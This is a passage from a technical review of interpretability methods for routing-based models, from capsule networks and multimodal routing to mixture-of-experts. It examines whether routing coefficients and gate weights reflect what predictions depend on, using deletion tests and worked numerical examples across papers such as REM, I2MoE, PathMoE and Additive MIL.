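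Multimodal models can show the same mismatch. *PQFA* (2026) describes a classifier for images with text whose gate gives somewhat more weight to the image. The paper warns against treating the gate's values as causal attributions, and notes that the gate need not give the text more weight even if removing the text hurts performance more.

A ranking by weight is sometimes the better one, though. *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) removed either the expert that received the most traffic or the one that a gradient method ranked first. Removing the gradient method's choice changed how the system routed its work more on a set of mathematics problems, but removing the expert with the most traffic changed it more on a set of programming tasks. Such changes don't necessarily affect the system's answers.

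### Keeping only the top capsules

The closest tests on capsule networks remove the lowest-ranked features. *Analyzing the Explanation and Interpretation Potential of Matrix Capsule Networks* (Bondarenko, AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas, 2023) reports one such test. A matrix capsule stores a feature's properties in a small grid of numbers and its activation as a separate number. The network routes these capsules with a clustering procedure called EM routing. The network in the paper recognised 97 per cent of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set.

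They ran all the training images through the network and averaged each connection's coefficient over the images. For each capsule, they then calculated the variance of its average coefficients across the capsules in the next layer. A capsule that spreads its weight evenly has a variance of 0, so they considered it unimportant.

In each of three routing layers, the top-ranked input capsules were kept and the rest were masked. The masked share was about 14 per cent in the first layer, 42 per cent in the second and 58 per cent in the last, which feeds the classes. Masking in any one layer left accuracy at 96 or 97 per cent. Masking in the last two together lowered it to 92 per cent, and masking in all three lowered it to 91 per cent.

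Bondarenko and colleagues describe this as a relative fall of at most 5.89 per cent and a good first step towards an explanation method. The network lost about a fifth of its capsules and still recognised most digits, but its error rate tripled, from 3 to 9 per cent. The masks on the last two layers lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point each when used separately and by five points together, so testing one layer at a time underestimated how much the masked capsules mattered.

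The main gap is that Bondarenko and colleagues did not test random masks, or masks that removed the top-ranked capsules instead. A network with hundreds of overlapping capsules might lose a random 58 per cent of those in one layer and still get 96 per cent of the digits right. If so, the accuracy would not be evidence that the coefficients identify the important capsules. They also chose how many capsules to keep based on the accuracy under each mask, which makes a good result more likely.

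Their ranking is also global, meaning it uses the same list for every image, and it can give low ranks to the capsules whose routing is most informative about individual images. Suppose one capsule sends 0.9 of its weight to "3" and 0.1 to "8" in half of the images, and the reverse in the other half. Its average coefficients are both 0.5, so its variance is 0 and it comes last. Another capsule always sends 0.7 to "3" and 0.3 to "8". Its variance is 0.04, so it ranks higher, although its coefficients never distinguish one image from another. A separate ranking for each class, which Bondarenko and colleagues suggest as future work, would help in this example, but explaining a single prediction requires a ranking for that image.

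Tawalbeh and Oramas (2023) come closer to this in *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures*. Their "forward" method selects capsules using the coefficients to all the classes, and their "backward" method uses only those to the predicted class, which are the ones a chart for one prediction would show. They also keep only the most active filters in the layer before the capsules. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

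| Routing and dataset | Whole network | Forward selection | Backward selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues' routing, handwritten digits | 99.1 | 95.1 | 78.5 |
| Sabour and colleagues' routing, house numbers | 91.0 | 88.3 | 87.2 |
| Sabour and colleagues' routing, CIFAR-10 | 84.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| EM routing, handwritten digits | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| EM routing, CIFAR-10 | 72.2 | 65.0 | 71.2 |

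On handwritten digits with the original routing, choosing the capsules with the largest coefficients to the predicted class worked much worse than choosing capsules without regard to that class. With EM routing, the two methods were almost equal on digits, and the backward method was better on CIFAR-10. So the coefficients to the predicted class aren't reliably the best ones to rank by. Again, there is no comparison with random capsules.

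The third row is hard to believe, because discarding most of a network shouldn't raise its accuracy from 84 to nearly 100 per cent. One possible cause is a leak, in which the choice of mask reveals the correct class. If images of ships keep one set of capsules and images of frogs another, the network can classify them by which capsules are missing. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* reports that earlier work found such leaks in the shapes of deletion masks. A leak doesn't fit well with the paper's description of the forward method, which should ignore the class, but the result still needs checking before it counts as evidence for the coefficients.

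Tawalbeh and Oramas also tested whether the selected capsules represent parts of the objects that the class capsules represent. They made a heat map of the pixels that affected each capsule, then measured how much of a lower capsule's map fell inside the region marked by the class capsule. With the most generous definition of that region, the average overlap was 31 per cent for handwritten digits and 73 per cent for CIFAR-10. With the strictest definition, the averages were 3 and 5 per cent. They conclude that capsules may not encode parts and wholes as clearly as the literature often states.

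This is weak evidence because their heat maps consist of scattered dots and the overlap measure favours smooth maps, a problem they acknowledge. Still, the evidence agrees with Mitterreiter and colleagues' failure to find a parse tree, and it is a reason to look at the image before describing a high coefficient as "this part belongs to that object".

### Ten routes through a patient's record

Hooman and colleagues removed entire types of input from their clinical model. The model uses hospital records from the MIMIC-IV database and combines clinical notes, chest X-rays, and "labs", which here means laboratory results and vital signs. One version predicts death using data from the first 48 hours of 6,677 intensive care stays. Another identifies 25 conditions using data from 11,230 complete stays.

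The coefficients of the ten routes add up to 1. Three routes carry a single kind of data, six carry ordered pairs, and one combines all three kinds. The order of a pair determines which kind of data collects information from the other. In the route "images given notes", each region of the X-ray uses attention to collect information from the notes, while in "notes given images", the passages of the notes collect information from the X-ray.

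The model predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.80. This is the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, and guessing would score 0.5. The AUROC fell to 0.72 without the coefficients, to 0.71 without the activations, and to 0.75 when simpler combinations replaced the directed pairs. The best competing model scored 0.77.

The coefficients therefore seem to help the model predict deaths. They matter less for the 25 conditions, where removing them lowered the average AUROC from 0.78 to 0.75. Hooman and colleagues report that removing coefficients or activations lowered F1 by 17 to 20 per cent, but this applies only to deaths. For the conditions, the falls were 6 and 10 per cent. Even a large fall shows only that the model benefits from weighting its routes, not that the route with the largest weight matters most to a given patient.

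To test the model's reliance on each kind of data, Hooman and colleagues disabled every route that used it and rescaled the remaining weights, without retraining. Removing the X-rays or the notes disables six of the ten routes, so the two results are comparable in that respect. However, they don't compare either result with the effect of disabling a different set of six routes.

The results for deaths show the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC was 0.76 with labs alone, 0.74 with labs and notes, 0.70 with labs and X-rays, and 0.80 with all three. Extra information shouldn't make predictions worse. The model always had all three inputs in training, so it probably handles some incomplete combinations badly. Part of the fall from 0.80 to 0.70 when the notes are removed would then reflect this problem rather than the value of the notes.

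Hooman and colleagues report F1 scores for individual conditions. The table shows four of the 25. Its last column gives the score a model would get by answering "yes" for every patient, calculated from how common the condition is.

| Condition | All data | Without X-rays | Without notes | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Conduction disorders of the heart | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
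| Respiratory failure | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Essential hypertension | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Hooman and colleagues interpret the unchanged F1 for hypertension as a sign that the model relies mainly on the labs. But 43 per cent of patients have hypertension, so a model that used none of the data could score 0.60. The unchanged F1 is therefore very weak evidence of what the model used.

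### Forty per cent on a route the model could do without

Acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes strokes, is the most revealing case. On average, 40 per cent of the model's weight for this condition (coefficient times activation) goes to the route "images given notes". Removing the X-rays, and with them this route and five others, lowered F1 only from 0.61 to 0.60, although anyone who saw the 40 per cent figure would probably conclude that the X-rays were important. The test set contains roughly 160 patients with the condition, so a few cases may account for this drop. Removing the notes lowered F1 to 0.12, about the same as answering "yes" for everyone.

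Hooman and colleagues conclude that their audit exposed a possible shortcut, in which certain words in the notes happen to correlate with signals in the images. They recommend examining such conditions more closely and perhaps adding training data. They may be right. The model's high score on a rare condition deserved suspicion, and it fell by 80 per cent without the notes, which shows how much it depends on them.

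But one would also expect a good model to rely on the notes here, because chest X-rays don't show the brain, while doctors may well mention a stroke or its symptoms in their notes. The F1 scores can't distinguish a shortcut from legitimate use of the notes, because the difference depends on which words the model uses. One could find out by deleting explicit mentions of the diagnosis from the notes, or by testing the model in a hospital where doctors take notes differently.

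The weight itself was misleading in either case. The route's attention step adds an average of note vectors to the image's own vectors, so the route could pass on mostly what the notes contain, even though its name suggests that it carries information from the X-ray. Tsai and colleagues' text-and-face feature could likewise pass on mostly the words. When the X-rays were missing, the weight moved to the route for notes alone, and the predictions stayed about as good. The 40 per cent may still describe the original computation correctly, since the route could have been active until another one replaced it, but it doesn't show that the model needed the X-ray.

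The deletion test, which compares F1 with and without each kind of data, would have shown that the notes were necessary and the X-rays were not, even if nobody had looked at the coefficients. But the coefficients made the result surprising enough to investigate, which is a modest argument for reporting them alongside the test.

Hooman and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the missing-data tests "validate that routing weights correspond to functional reliance". Some results support this. The model puts more weight on images for respiratory conditions than for most others, and their average F1 fell by 22.5 per cent without the X-rays, compared with about 7 per cent for heart conditions. But the model also puts 32 per cent of its weight on the labs for complications of medical care, and only 22 per cent for metabolic conditions such as diabetes. If weight measured reliance, F1 should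 fall less for the complications than for the metabolic conditions when the notes or X-rays are missing. Instead, it fell by 6.5 per cent without the notes and 8.7 per cent without the X-rays, compared with 1.9 per cent for the metabolic conditions in both tests.

They explain this mismatch, like the one for strokes, as a gap in the model's reasoning. They take agreement between the weights and the deletions as evidence of coherent reasoning but blame the model for any disagreement, so no result could count against the weights. A fairer test would add up the weight on all routes that use images for each of the 25 conditions and check how well this total predicts the loss when images are removed.

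Conduction disorders also show that a group average can hide a large drop in one condition. Without the notes, F1 for these disorders falls from 0.57 to 0.29, but the average for the eight heart and circulation conditions falls only from 0.54 to 0.46. Hooman and colleagues do not single out conduction disorders.

### From groups of patients to one patient

Even perfect agreement over 25 conditions would not validate the weights for one patient. F1, like accuracy, can stay the same while the model becomes right about some patients and wrong about others. Removing six routes at once also can't show which of them mattered.

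Hooman and colleagues present the weights for three patients, one each with a heart attack, a collapsed lung and diabetes with complications. The weights look medically sensible. For example, the patient with diabetes came in with pneumonia but had extremely high blood sugar, and the model put most of its weight for diabetes on the labs and notes. But Hooman and colleagues report no deletions for these patients, so the examples show only that the explanations are plausible. The model is also unreliable on all three conditions, with F1 scores of 0.28, 0.34 and 0.35, so sensible-looking weights could easily accompany a wrong prediction.

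The missing test would take little compute, since ten routes give only 1,024 combinations. One could remove each route separately, then all the routes that use X-rays, then all those that use notes, and compare the effect of each removal with that of removing every other set of the same size. Suppose a patient's predicted probability of a stroke is 0.90, but drops to 0.88 without the X-ray routes and to 0.10 without the note routes. The doctor should then recheck the notes, even if the largest weight in the chart belongs to a route named after the X-ray.

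## Designing models whose weights say more

The tests described so far leave the model as it is, but someone still building a model can also design it so that its weights are easier to interpret. Researchers have tried to make routing coefficients sharper, to tie each feature to one class, and to train experts for named roles. A few have built models that output contributions directly.

### Fewer routing patterns

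Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, began by measuring how disordered ordinary routing is. They ran a trained capsule network on the handwritten digits of the MNIST test set and saved the last-round coefficients from every lower capsule to the predicted digit. They rounded each coefficient to one of a few levels, such as 11, so that each image gave a string of rounded values, which they call its parse tree. They then counted how often each tree occurred among the images predicted to be the same digit and calculated the entropy:

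H_j = −Σ_t P_j(t) log₂ P_j(t)

Here P_j(t) is the share of the images predicted as digit j that have tree t. The entropy is 0 if all the images have the same tree, and about 10 if each of 1,000 images has its own. The average over the ten digits was 9.53, which corresponds to about 740 equally common trees per digit. Nearly every image had its own tree, partly because moving a single coefficient to the next level gives a different tree.

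Their technique, routing entropy minimization (REM), lowers this number by pruning. During training, it shrinks and then removes the parameters that hardly affect the network's error. On MNIST, it removed 86 per cent of the parameters and left accuracy unchanged at 99.56 per cent. The entropy fell to 4.16, equivalent to about 18 equally common trees per digit. For the digit 9, the number of different trees fell from 957 to 9.

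Rounding is also a mild version of the replacement test, since it replaces every coefficient with a nearby value. In *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks*, rounding lowered the accuracy of an unpruned network on CIFAR-10 from 79.9 to 78.4 per cent and made almost no difference on MNIST. Charting these networks' coefficients to one decimal place would therefore lose little, at least on average.

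A low entropy doesn't mean that the coefficients are sharp. Three very different networks would all score a perfect 0:

- one that always splits every capsule's weight evenly over the ten digits
- one in which each capsule always sends nearly all its weight to the same digit, whatever the image shows
- one in which every capsule sends all its weight to the correct digit

Renzulli and colleagues acknowledge the first case. With a single routing round, their network has an entropy of 0 because every coefficient is equal. After one epoch of training, when the coefficients were still almost equal, the entropy was only 1.83.

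A trained network can also get the best entropy score while having hardly any routing to interpret. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* applies REM to several designs, and a compact network called Efficient-CapsNet has the lowest entropy on CIFAR-10, at 0.25 before pruning and 0.005 afterwards. The thesis explains that this network's coefficients collapse to similar values on all but simple datasets, so it builds no proper parse tree.

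Pruning can also leave misleading coefficients. If REM sets every number in a matrix W_ij to 0, the vote f_i W_ij and its agreement with the concept are 0 for every image. But the coefficient stays above 0, because the softmax only produces positive numbers. If the starting scores are equal, a capsule whose ten matrices are all 0 has a coefficient of 0.1 for each digit in every image. On a chart this looks like a weak but very reliable connection, although the capsule contributes nothing.

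Reducing the number of trees also makes individual predictions harder to explain. If all 9s had the same tree, the chart for one of them would show only that the network answered "9". With nine trees, the chart shows which of nine groups the image belongs to, which can be informative. Renzulli and colleagues overlaid the images in each group and showed that some groups of 0s differ in rotation or position, and some groups of 7s and 9s differ in which part of the digit they share. But a chart for one image can't distinguish it from the others in its group.

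The ideal, a perfect parse tree, would make the chart even less useful for ranking features. Each capsule that detects part of an object would send all its weight to the correct class. Every relevant feature would then have a coefficient of 1 for the predicted label, and all the bars in the chart would be equally tall.

A small set of trees makes testing easier. To find out whether the choice of tree matters for one image of a 9, one could run the network with each of the nine trees' coefficients in turn and see whether the output changes. REM's evaluation covers only accuracy, entropy and heat maps. The thesis calculates the heat maps by multiplying each capsule's length by its coefficient, so they leave out the vote, as Tsai and colleagues' charts do. On photographs of pets, the pruned network's maps concentrate more on the animals and less on people or cages. Most viewers would hope to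 see this, but it doesn't establish what the prediction depended on.

REM also works poorly when the network has a decoder, which learns to redraw the input from the class capsules. The entropy on MNIST then falls only from 9.88 to 9.40. The thesis suggests that the decoder makes the class capsules store richer information about each image. It concludes that extracting an ideal parse tree with perfectly interpretable capsules from complex images isn't yet possible.

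### Sharper coefficients

A model's designer can sharpen the coefficients without changing anything else. In the worked example with text and audio, tripling every score before the softmax raises the coefficients for "positive" from 0.92 and 0.82 to 0.999 and 0.989. With the readout vector (0.1, 2), the contributions become 0.20 for text and 2.08 for audio. The audio feature still supplies nine tenths of the logit, even though the text feature still has the larger coefficient. A chart of the coefficients becomes easier to read, because each feature clearly goes to one label, but it's no better at showing which feature mattered.

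Some networks replace the softmax with a function that can produce exact zeros. *ParseCaps* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a capsule network for medical images. The simplest such function subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to 0, with the threshold chosen so that the results add up to 1. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0. The softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for the same scores, so the new weights no longer show the uncertainty.

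A feature with a coefficient of exactly 0 adds nothing to the weighted sum, whatever its vote, whereas a large vote can make up for a small softmax weight. A zero is therefore more informative than a high coefficient, which can still give a product close to 0 if the vote is small.

ParseCaps weakens this guarantee because its routing adds the results of two branches. The first uses the sparse weights to set how much each lower capsule passes to each upper one. The second reweights the individual numbers inside the capsules, so a lower capsule with a weight of 0 in the first branch can still affect the upper capsule through the second. It can also influence the other capsules' weights, because the network computes the upper capsules' initial predictions from the whole lower layer.

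Geng and colleagues also try to give the capsules medical meanings. In photographs of skin lesions, for example, they want one capsule to stand for "irregular streaks" and another for "blue-whitish veil". They add two terms to the training loss. The first pushes a capsule's length above 0.9 when its clinical sign is present and below 0.1 when it is absent. The second, a triplet loss, trains each sign's capsule to be closer to the phrase for that sign than the capsules for other signs are.

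On PH2, a collection of 200 such photographs, both terms together reduced the distance between the network's signs and the doctors' labels from 4.02 to 0.98. Most of the reduction came from the triplet loss, which alone reduced the distance to 1.13, while the length term alone reduced it only to 3.93. Accuracy rose from 94.9 to 97.5 per cent, but the test set contained only a tenth of the photographs, so each test photograph accounts for five percentage points.

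These capsules can be accurate without explaining the diagnosis. In the architecture the paper describes, one layer computes the class capsules that make the prediction, and a separate layer computes the capsules for clinical signs. The network could correctly identify irregular streaks but base its diagnosis on something else. Computing the diagnosis from the clinical signs alone would remove this possibility, though it might reduce accuracy if the list of signs were incomplete.

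Geng and colleagues concede that their network isn't a strict parse tree. They decided against giving each capsule a single parent because that would discard too many features and lead to overfitting, where a network learns details of the training images that don't carry over to new ones.

Entropy can also be part of the routing procedure. In the last round of routing in *EADR* (2025), Babaei, Pham and colleagues calculate the entropy of the weights into each upper capsule. They multiply it by a learned number λ and subtract the result from the capsule's weighted sum of votes. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.7 per cent, compared with 84.2 for ordinary routing. They also claim better interpretability but report no test of it.

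The mechanism gives little reason to expect sharper coefficients. The subtraction comes after the network has computed the last-round coefficients, so it can't sharpen them directly. It is also small, since λ settled at about 0.005 and the entropy of 1,000 weights is at most 6.9, which means it changes each number in the sum by at most about 0.035. The term could still influence the coefficients through training, but finding out would require measuring them.

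Babaei and colleagues also describe EntrLoss, an earlier method that adds the entropy of the routing weights to the training loss, which directly pushes the network to make one weight dominate. EntrLoss is the more obvious choice for a builder who wants sharp coefficients, but the network could reduce the entropy just as well by assigning features to labels in a way that has little to do with those features' contributions.

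### One capsule for each class

Ordinary routing doesn't tie particular capsules to particular classes, so a second training run could pair them differently. Wang and colleagues attribute the tangled connections between capsules and cell types in scCapsNet to "random association" during routing.

Their updated network, scCapsNet-mask, reserves one capsule for each cell type. After each softmax, it multiplies the table of coefficients by a mask with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so each capsule is assigned to the same cell type in every training run. Accuracy stayed comparable to the original network's, at around 99 per cent for mouse retinal cells, 97 for human blood cells and 90 for kidney cells.

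The price is that very little routing remains. With the mask, each cell type receives a single vote:

c_j = r_jj (f_j W_jj)

The coefficient r_jj can still vary from cell to cell, because the network computes the softmax before it applies the mask. But it changes only the length of the vote, and it can't show which of several features supported the cell type, since there is only one. The explanation must therefore come entirely from the encoder, where the search for genes takes place.

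The lengths of the output capsules are more informative than the coefficients here, because the lengths don't have to add up to 1. Wang and colleagues trained the network on three types of mature blood cell and then tested it on stem cells and other immature cells. One immature cell produced outputs of 0.146, 0.108 and 0.126, which indicate little evidence for any of the three types. If these outputs were rescaled to add up to 1, they would be 0.38, 0.28 and 0.33, and the cell would look the same as one with strong but evenly divided evidence.

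The largest output served as a measure of maturity. As it increased across cells, genes typical of each mature type gradually became more active, and stem-cell genes became less active. In brain tissue, one spot had outputs of 0.63 and 0.82 for two cell types and probably contained both. Model builders can show how strong the evidence is, as well as how it is divided, by reporting these unnormalised outputs beside the routing coefficients.

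### Experts with assigned roles

Multimodal Routing names its features after the streams they receive, so a text-and-face feature may still contain only information from the text. In *I2MoE*, Xin, Yun and colleagues (2025) try to train each part of the model to have its intended meaning. They start from a theory that divides the information in two inputs into three kinds. Unique information is available from only one input, redundant information from either, and synergistic information only from both together.

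For a model with n inputs, they train n experts for unique information, one for redundant information and one for synergistic information. Every expert receives all the inputs and produces its own logits. A gate then computes a weight for each expert from the same inputs, and the final output is the weighted sum:

logit_j = Σ_e w_e logit_ej

During training, the model runs each expert several times per example, first with complete inputs and then with one input at a time replaced by random numbers. Suppose the inputs are a film's poster and its plot summary. The poster expert's output should stay nearly the same when the summary is replaced and change when the poster is replaced. The redundancy expert should give similar outputs in all three runs. The synergy expert's output should change when either input is replaced. An extra loss term trains the experts for these roles.

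This is a stronger basis for naming an expert than the list of its inputs, but the loss can reward behaviour that doesn't match the name. For classification, it compares the redundancy and synergy experts' outputs by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector. If the redundancy expert's logits shrink from (2, −1) to (0.2, −0.1) when the poster is missing, the similarity is still 1, although the expert has lost most of its confidence. The synergy expert could satisfy its loss without combining the poster and the plot, by learning to detect random numbers and reverse its output when they appear.

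The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. ADNI is a collection of brain scans, genetic data and other records for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. MOSI contains video reviews, and ENRICO contains screens from phone apps. MulT, the encoder in Multimodal Routing, is both the baseline here and the building block for the experts.

| Model | ADNI | MOSI | ENRICO |
|---|---|---|---|
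| MulT alone | 59.6 | 68.8 | 47.4 |
| I2MoE with MulT | 65.1 | 71.9 | 48.2 |
| I2MoE without the loss for roles | 58.7 | 69.5 | 47.6 |
| I2MoE with the same gate weights for every example | 59.3 | 68.5 | 47.5 |

I2MoE has 6.7 million parameters on ADNI, and MulT has 1.1 million. Size alone doesn't explain I2MoE's gain there, because the version without the loss for roles has the same experts and does no better than MulT. The differences on ENRICO are within the spread between runs. In predicting deaths from hospital records, accuracy fell from 72.4 to 69.8 per cent and AUROC hardly changed. On MOSI, a simpler method of combining the inputs reached 76.6 per cent.

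The last row shows a version of the test that replaces coefficients with averages, but with the model retrained. The results suggest that weights specific to each example help on ADNI and MOSI. But the capsule experiments showed that such a gain can arise during training, so it doesn't prove that the finished model relies on the weights. MOSI is a good reason for caution because Xin and colleagues describe its weights as evenly distributed, yet the version with shared weights was 3.5 points less accurate.

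I2MoE's charts for single predictions improve on those of Multimodal Routing. In one example, the model correctly labels a film as animation, and the chart shows each expert's logit, its gate weight and the product of the two. The poster expert and the redundancy expert have positive logits, and the synergy expert has a negative one. The final logit is the sum of the products, so each product is a contribution in the sense used here, with the right sign and size.

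The global interpretation leaves out the logits and reports only the weights, so it has the same problem as before. The paper concludes from the even weights on MOSI that all experts contributed equally, but the experts' logits may differ widely. Averaging the size of each product of weight and logit over the dataset instead would take no extra runs of the model.

Xin and colleagues asked 15 people to judge the gate weights for 20 films each. They found 70.4 per cent of the weights mostly or completely sensible and 9.7 per cent not very sensible or not sensible at all. This is encouraging evidence that the weights are plausible. Testing whether they are faithful would require a different experiment, such as removing the expert with the largest contribution and comparing the effect with that of removing each of the others. The result is hard to predict because the full model beat the single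 experts by as little as 0.6 points on MOSI, so several other experts may be able to replace the one that contributes most to the prediction for a given review.

### Brain tumours and nearly equal weights

*PathMoE* (Yu, Nguyen and colleagues, March 2026) applied the design to brain tumours in children and young adults. The model combines microscope slides, pathology reports and graphs that record which cell nuclei lie next to one another. It has one expert for each input, one for synergy and one for redundancy. It sorts 199 cases into four tumour groups.

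The model's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four groups, was 0.799, compared with 0.762 for a similar model that used only the slides. Slides and reports without the graphs scored 0.763, so the graphs appear to account for nearly the whole gain. But 0.025 of the 0.036 added with the graphs comes from a rise of 0.1 in the F1 score for ependymoma, one of the four groups. The published scores fit a test with one ependymoma in each of ten rounds, in which case a single tumour produced that rise. Slides and graphs without the reports scored 0.691, which is lower than slides alone.

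Yu and colleagues use the gate weights to explain four cases that the slide-only model got wrong and the full model got right.

| Case | Slide expert | Report expert | Graph expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.167 | 0.173 |
| 2 | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.211 | 0.176 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 0.233 | 0.181 | 0.144 |

They call the graph expert's weights "non-trivial" and infer that the arrangement of the cells helped to correct the errors. However, the five experts' weights add up to 1, so a gate whose output did not depend on the patient could give each expert 0.2. The graph expert's weight is barely above 0.2 in two cases and below it in the other two. In the fourth case, it is the smallest of the three weights shown.

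A neuropathologist's comments on the four tumours mention features that a graph of nuclei could record, such as dense cells. This makes the account plausible, but the weights don't support it. The graph expert may still have been decisive, because a large logit can make up for a modest weight. Yu and colleagues could test this by listing each expert's contribution to the correct and the mistaken diagnosis, then removing the graph expert to see whether the mistake returns.

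### Masking words and image patches

Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) extend I2MoE in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*. The original model compresses each input into a single vector before the experts receive it, so it can't show which words or parts of an image an expert used. The new version keeps a separate vector for every word and image patch, and scores each one for every expert using a method that combines attention with gradients.

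Kim and colleagues masked the highest-scoring words and patches and compared the damage with that from masking the same number at random. Masking the highest-scoring ones did more damage on all three datasets, which is good evidence for the attribution scores but not for the gate weights, which play no part in the ranking. The damage was also larger than in an ordinary transformer with the same encoders. They interpret this as greater faithfulness, but the new model may simply be more sensitive to missing inputs.

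Their second test concerns pairs made up of one word and one image patch. They measure synergy with the Shapley interaction index, which averages the following quantity over many sets S of other features that are left in place:

f(S with both) − f(S with the word) − f(S with the patch) + f(S)

Here f is the expert's logit for the correct label. The quantity is positive if the word and the patch add more together than they do separately. A second score, meant to find redundant pairs, is high when the better of the two adds a lot by itself and the other adds nothing further.

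Three invented pairs show what the scores can distinguish. The expert's logit is 0 without the word or the patch, and S is the same throughout.

| Pair | Logit with word only | With patch only | With both | Interaction | Redundancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Synergistic | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Only the word matters | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The first and third pairs have the same redundancy score, although the patch in the third is useless. Kim and colleagues consider only words and patches with high attribution scores, which should exclude many useless ones, but the formula itself doesn't require both members of a pair to be informative.

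They then masked the top 5 per cent of word-patch pairs, removing both the word and the patch, and compared this with masking random pairs from the same pool. MM-IMDb contains film posters and plots, and MMHS150K contains tweets with images, which the model checks for hate speech. The table gives micro-F1 for MM-IMDb and accuracy for the other two.

| Masking | MM-IMDb | ENRICO | MMHS150K |
|---|---|---|---|
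| None | 0.679 | 0.548 | 0.700 |
| Random pairs, synergy expert | 0.570 | 0.514 | 0.680 |
| Top synergy pairs | 0.560 | 0.480 | 0.680 |
| Random pairs, redundancy expert | 0.614 | 0.524 | 0.684 |
| Top redundancy pairs | 0.593 | 0.517 | 0.675 |

Masking the top pairs did more damage than masking random ones in five of the six comparisons, though the paper states that it did so consistently. The exception was synergy pairs on the tweets, where masking the top pairs was no worse than masking random ones (0.6798 against 0.6796). For redundant pairs on ENRICO, the figures are consistent with a test set of 292 screens, which would make the difference two screens. All these results come from one trained model per dataset.

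Even a clear difference wouldn't confirm the experts' roles, because removing both members of a pair causes a drop of 3 in every row of the invented example. Removing one expert at a time would distinguish the roles. In a redundant pair, removing either expert causes no drop, while in a synergistic pair, removing either causes the full drop of 3.

The new version also scored better than the original I2MoE, with micro-F1 on MM-IMDb rising from 60.3 to 67.9 per cent. Some of this gain may come from its stronger encoders.

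Gates are probably even harder to interpret when nobody assigns the experts a role. *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that no single idea captures what an expert in a language model responds to. A label such as "the grammar expert" would describe only part of what the expert does, and a high gate weight would reveal little about why the gate selected it. The warning in *PQFA* against treating gate values as causal attributions also applies to models with named experts, until someone tests those values by removing the experts.

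### Models built to report contributions

Another approach is to leave the weights as they are and design the last stage so that it produces exact contributions. Javed and colleagues (2022) do this for microscope slides in *Additive MIL*. An ordinary attention model first adds up the weighted patch vectors and then applies a classifier g to the total. Additive MIL applies the classifier to each weighted patch separately and adds up the results:

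ordinary score = g(Σ_i a_i h_i)

additive score = Σ_i g(a_i h_i)

Here h_i is the vector of patch i and a_i its attention weight. Even if g is a non-linear network, each patch has a signed contribution to each class, and the contributions add up to the class score. A doctor can see which tissue counted for or against "tumour", so a high attention weight on healthy tissue is no longer confusing.

An additive model is clearer, but its last stage is more limited in what it can compute. Suppose each weighted patch is a single number and g subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with 0. If two patches each have a value of 0.8, an ordinary model applies g to their sum and gives a score of 0.6, while an additive model applies g to each patch separately and gives a score of 0. An additive model can still represent evidence that counts only in combination if an earlier layer has combined it, but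 then the contribution of one patch includes information from others.

If the attention weights add up to 1 over the patches, removing one patch raises the weights of the others, so a patch's exact contribution doesn't predict the effect of deleting it, as in a routing layer.

The Concept Transformer, which Rigotti and colleagues introduced in 2022, comes closer to making the weights themselves sufficient. It connects the patches of an image to a list of attributes with names, such as the colour of a bird's wings. The logit for each class is then

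logit_j = Σ_k β_k γ_kj

where β_k is the average attention weight between the patches and attribute k, and γ_kj is a number that stays the same for every image after training. If "red wings" has a weight of 0.3 and its number for "cardinal" is 5, it adds 1.5 to that logit. A user needs to see the table of γ values only once, because everything specific to an image is in the attention weights.

Tsai and colleagues wanted to read their coefficients the same way, but Multimodal Routing multiplies each coefficient by the product of the readout vector and the vote, which changes with every clip. The Concept Transformer avoids this because its attention weights multiply vectors that belong to the attributes, not to the image. This justifies calling its last step faithful by design.

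Separate evidence is needed to show that an attribute's name is accurate. Rigotti and colleagues can train the attention weights to match human annotations, but a weight for "red wings" may still respond to red berries near the bird. The formula would correctly give the attribute's contribution to the logit as 1.5, but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion about the image. Testing the name requires changing the image, for example by recolouring the wings but not the berries.

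A builder could adapt Multimodal Routing along the same lines by replacing the product of readout vector and vote with one learned number for each pair of feature and label, or 49 numbers for the sentiment task. The activations and coefficients would then contain all the information specific to a clip, and multiplying them by the learned numbers would give the contributions. The model would lose some flexibility, because a cheerful voice and a sad one could affect the logits differently only by changing the activations or the routing. It is unclear whether the model would still match the original's accuracy, but testing this would take little compute with only seven features.
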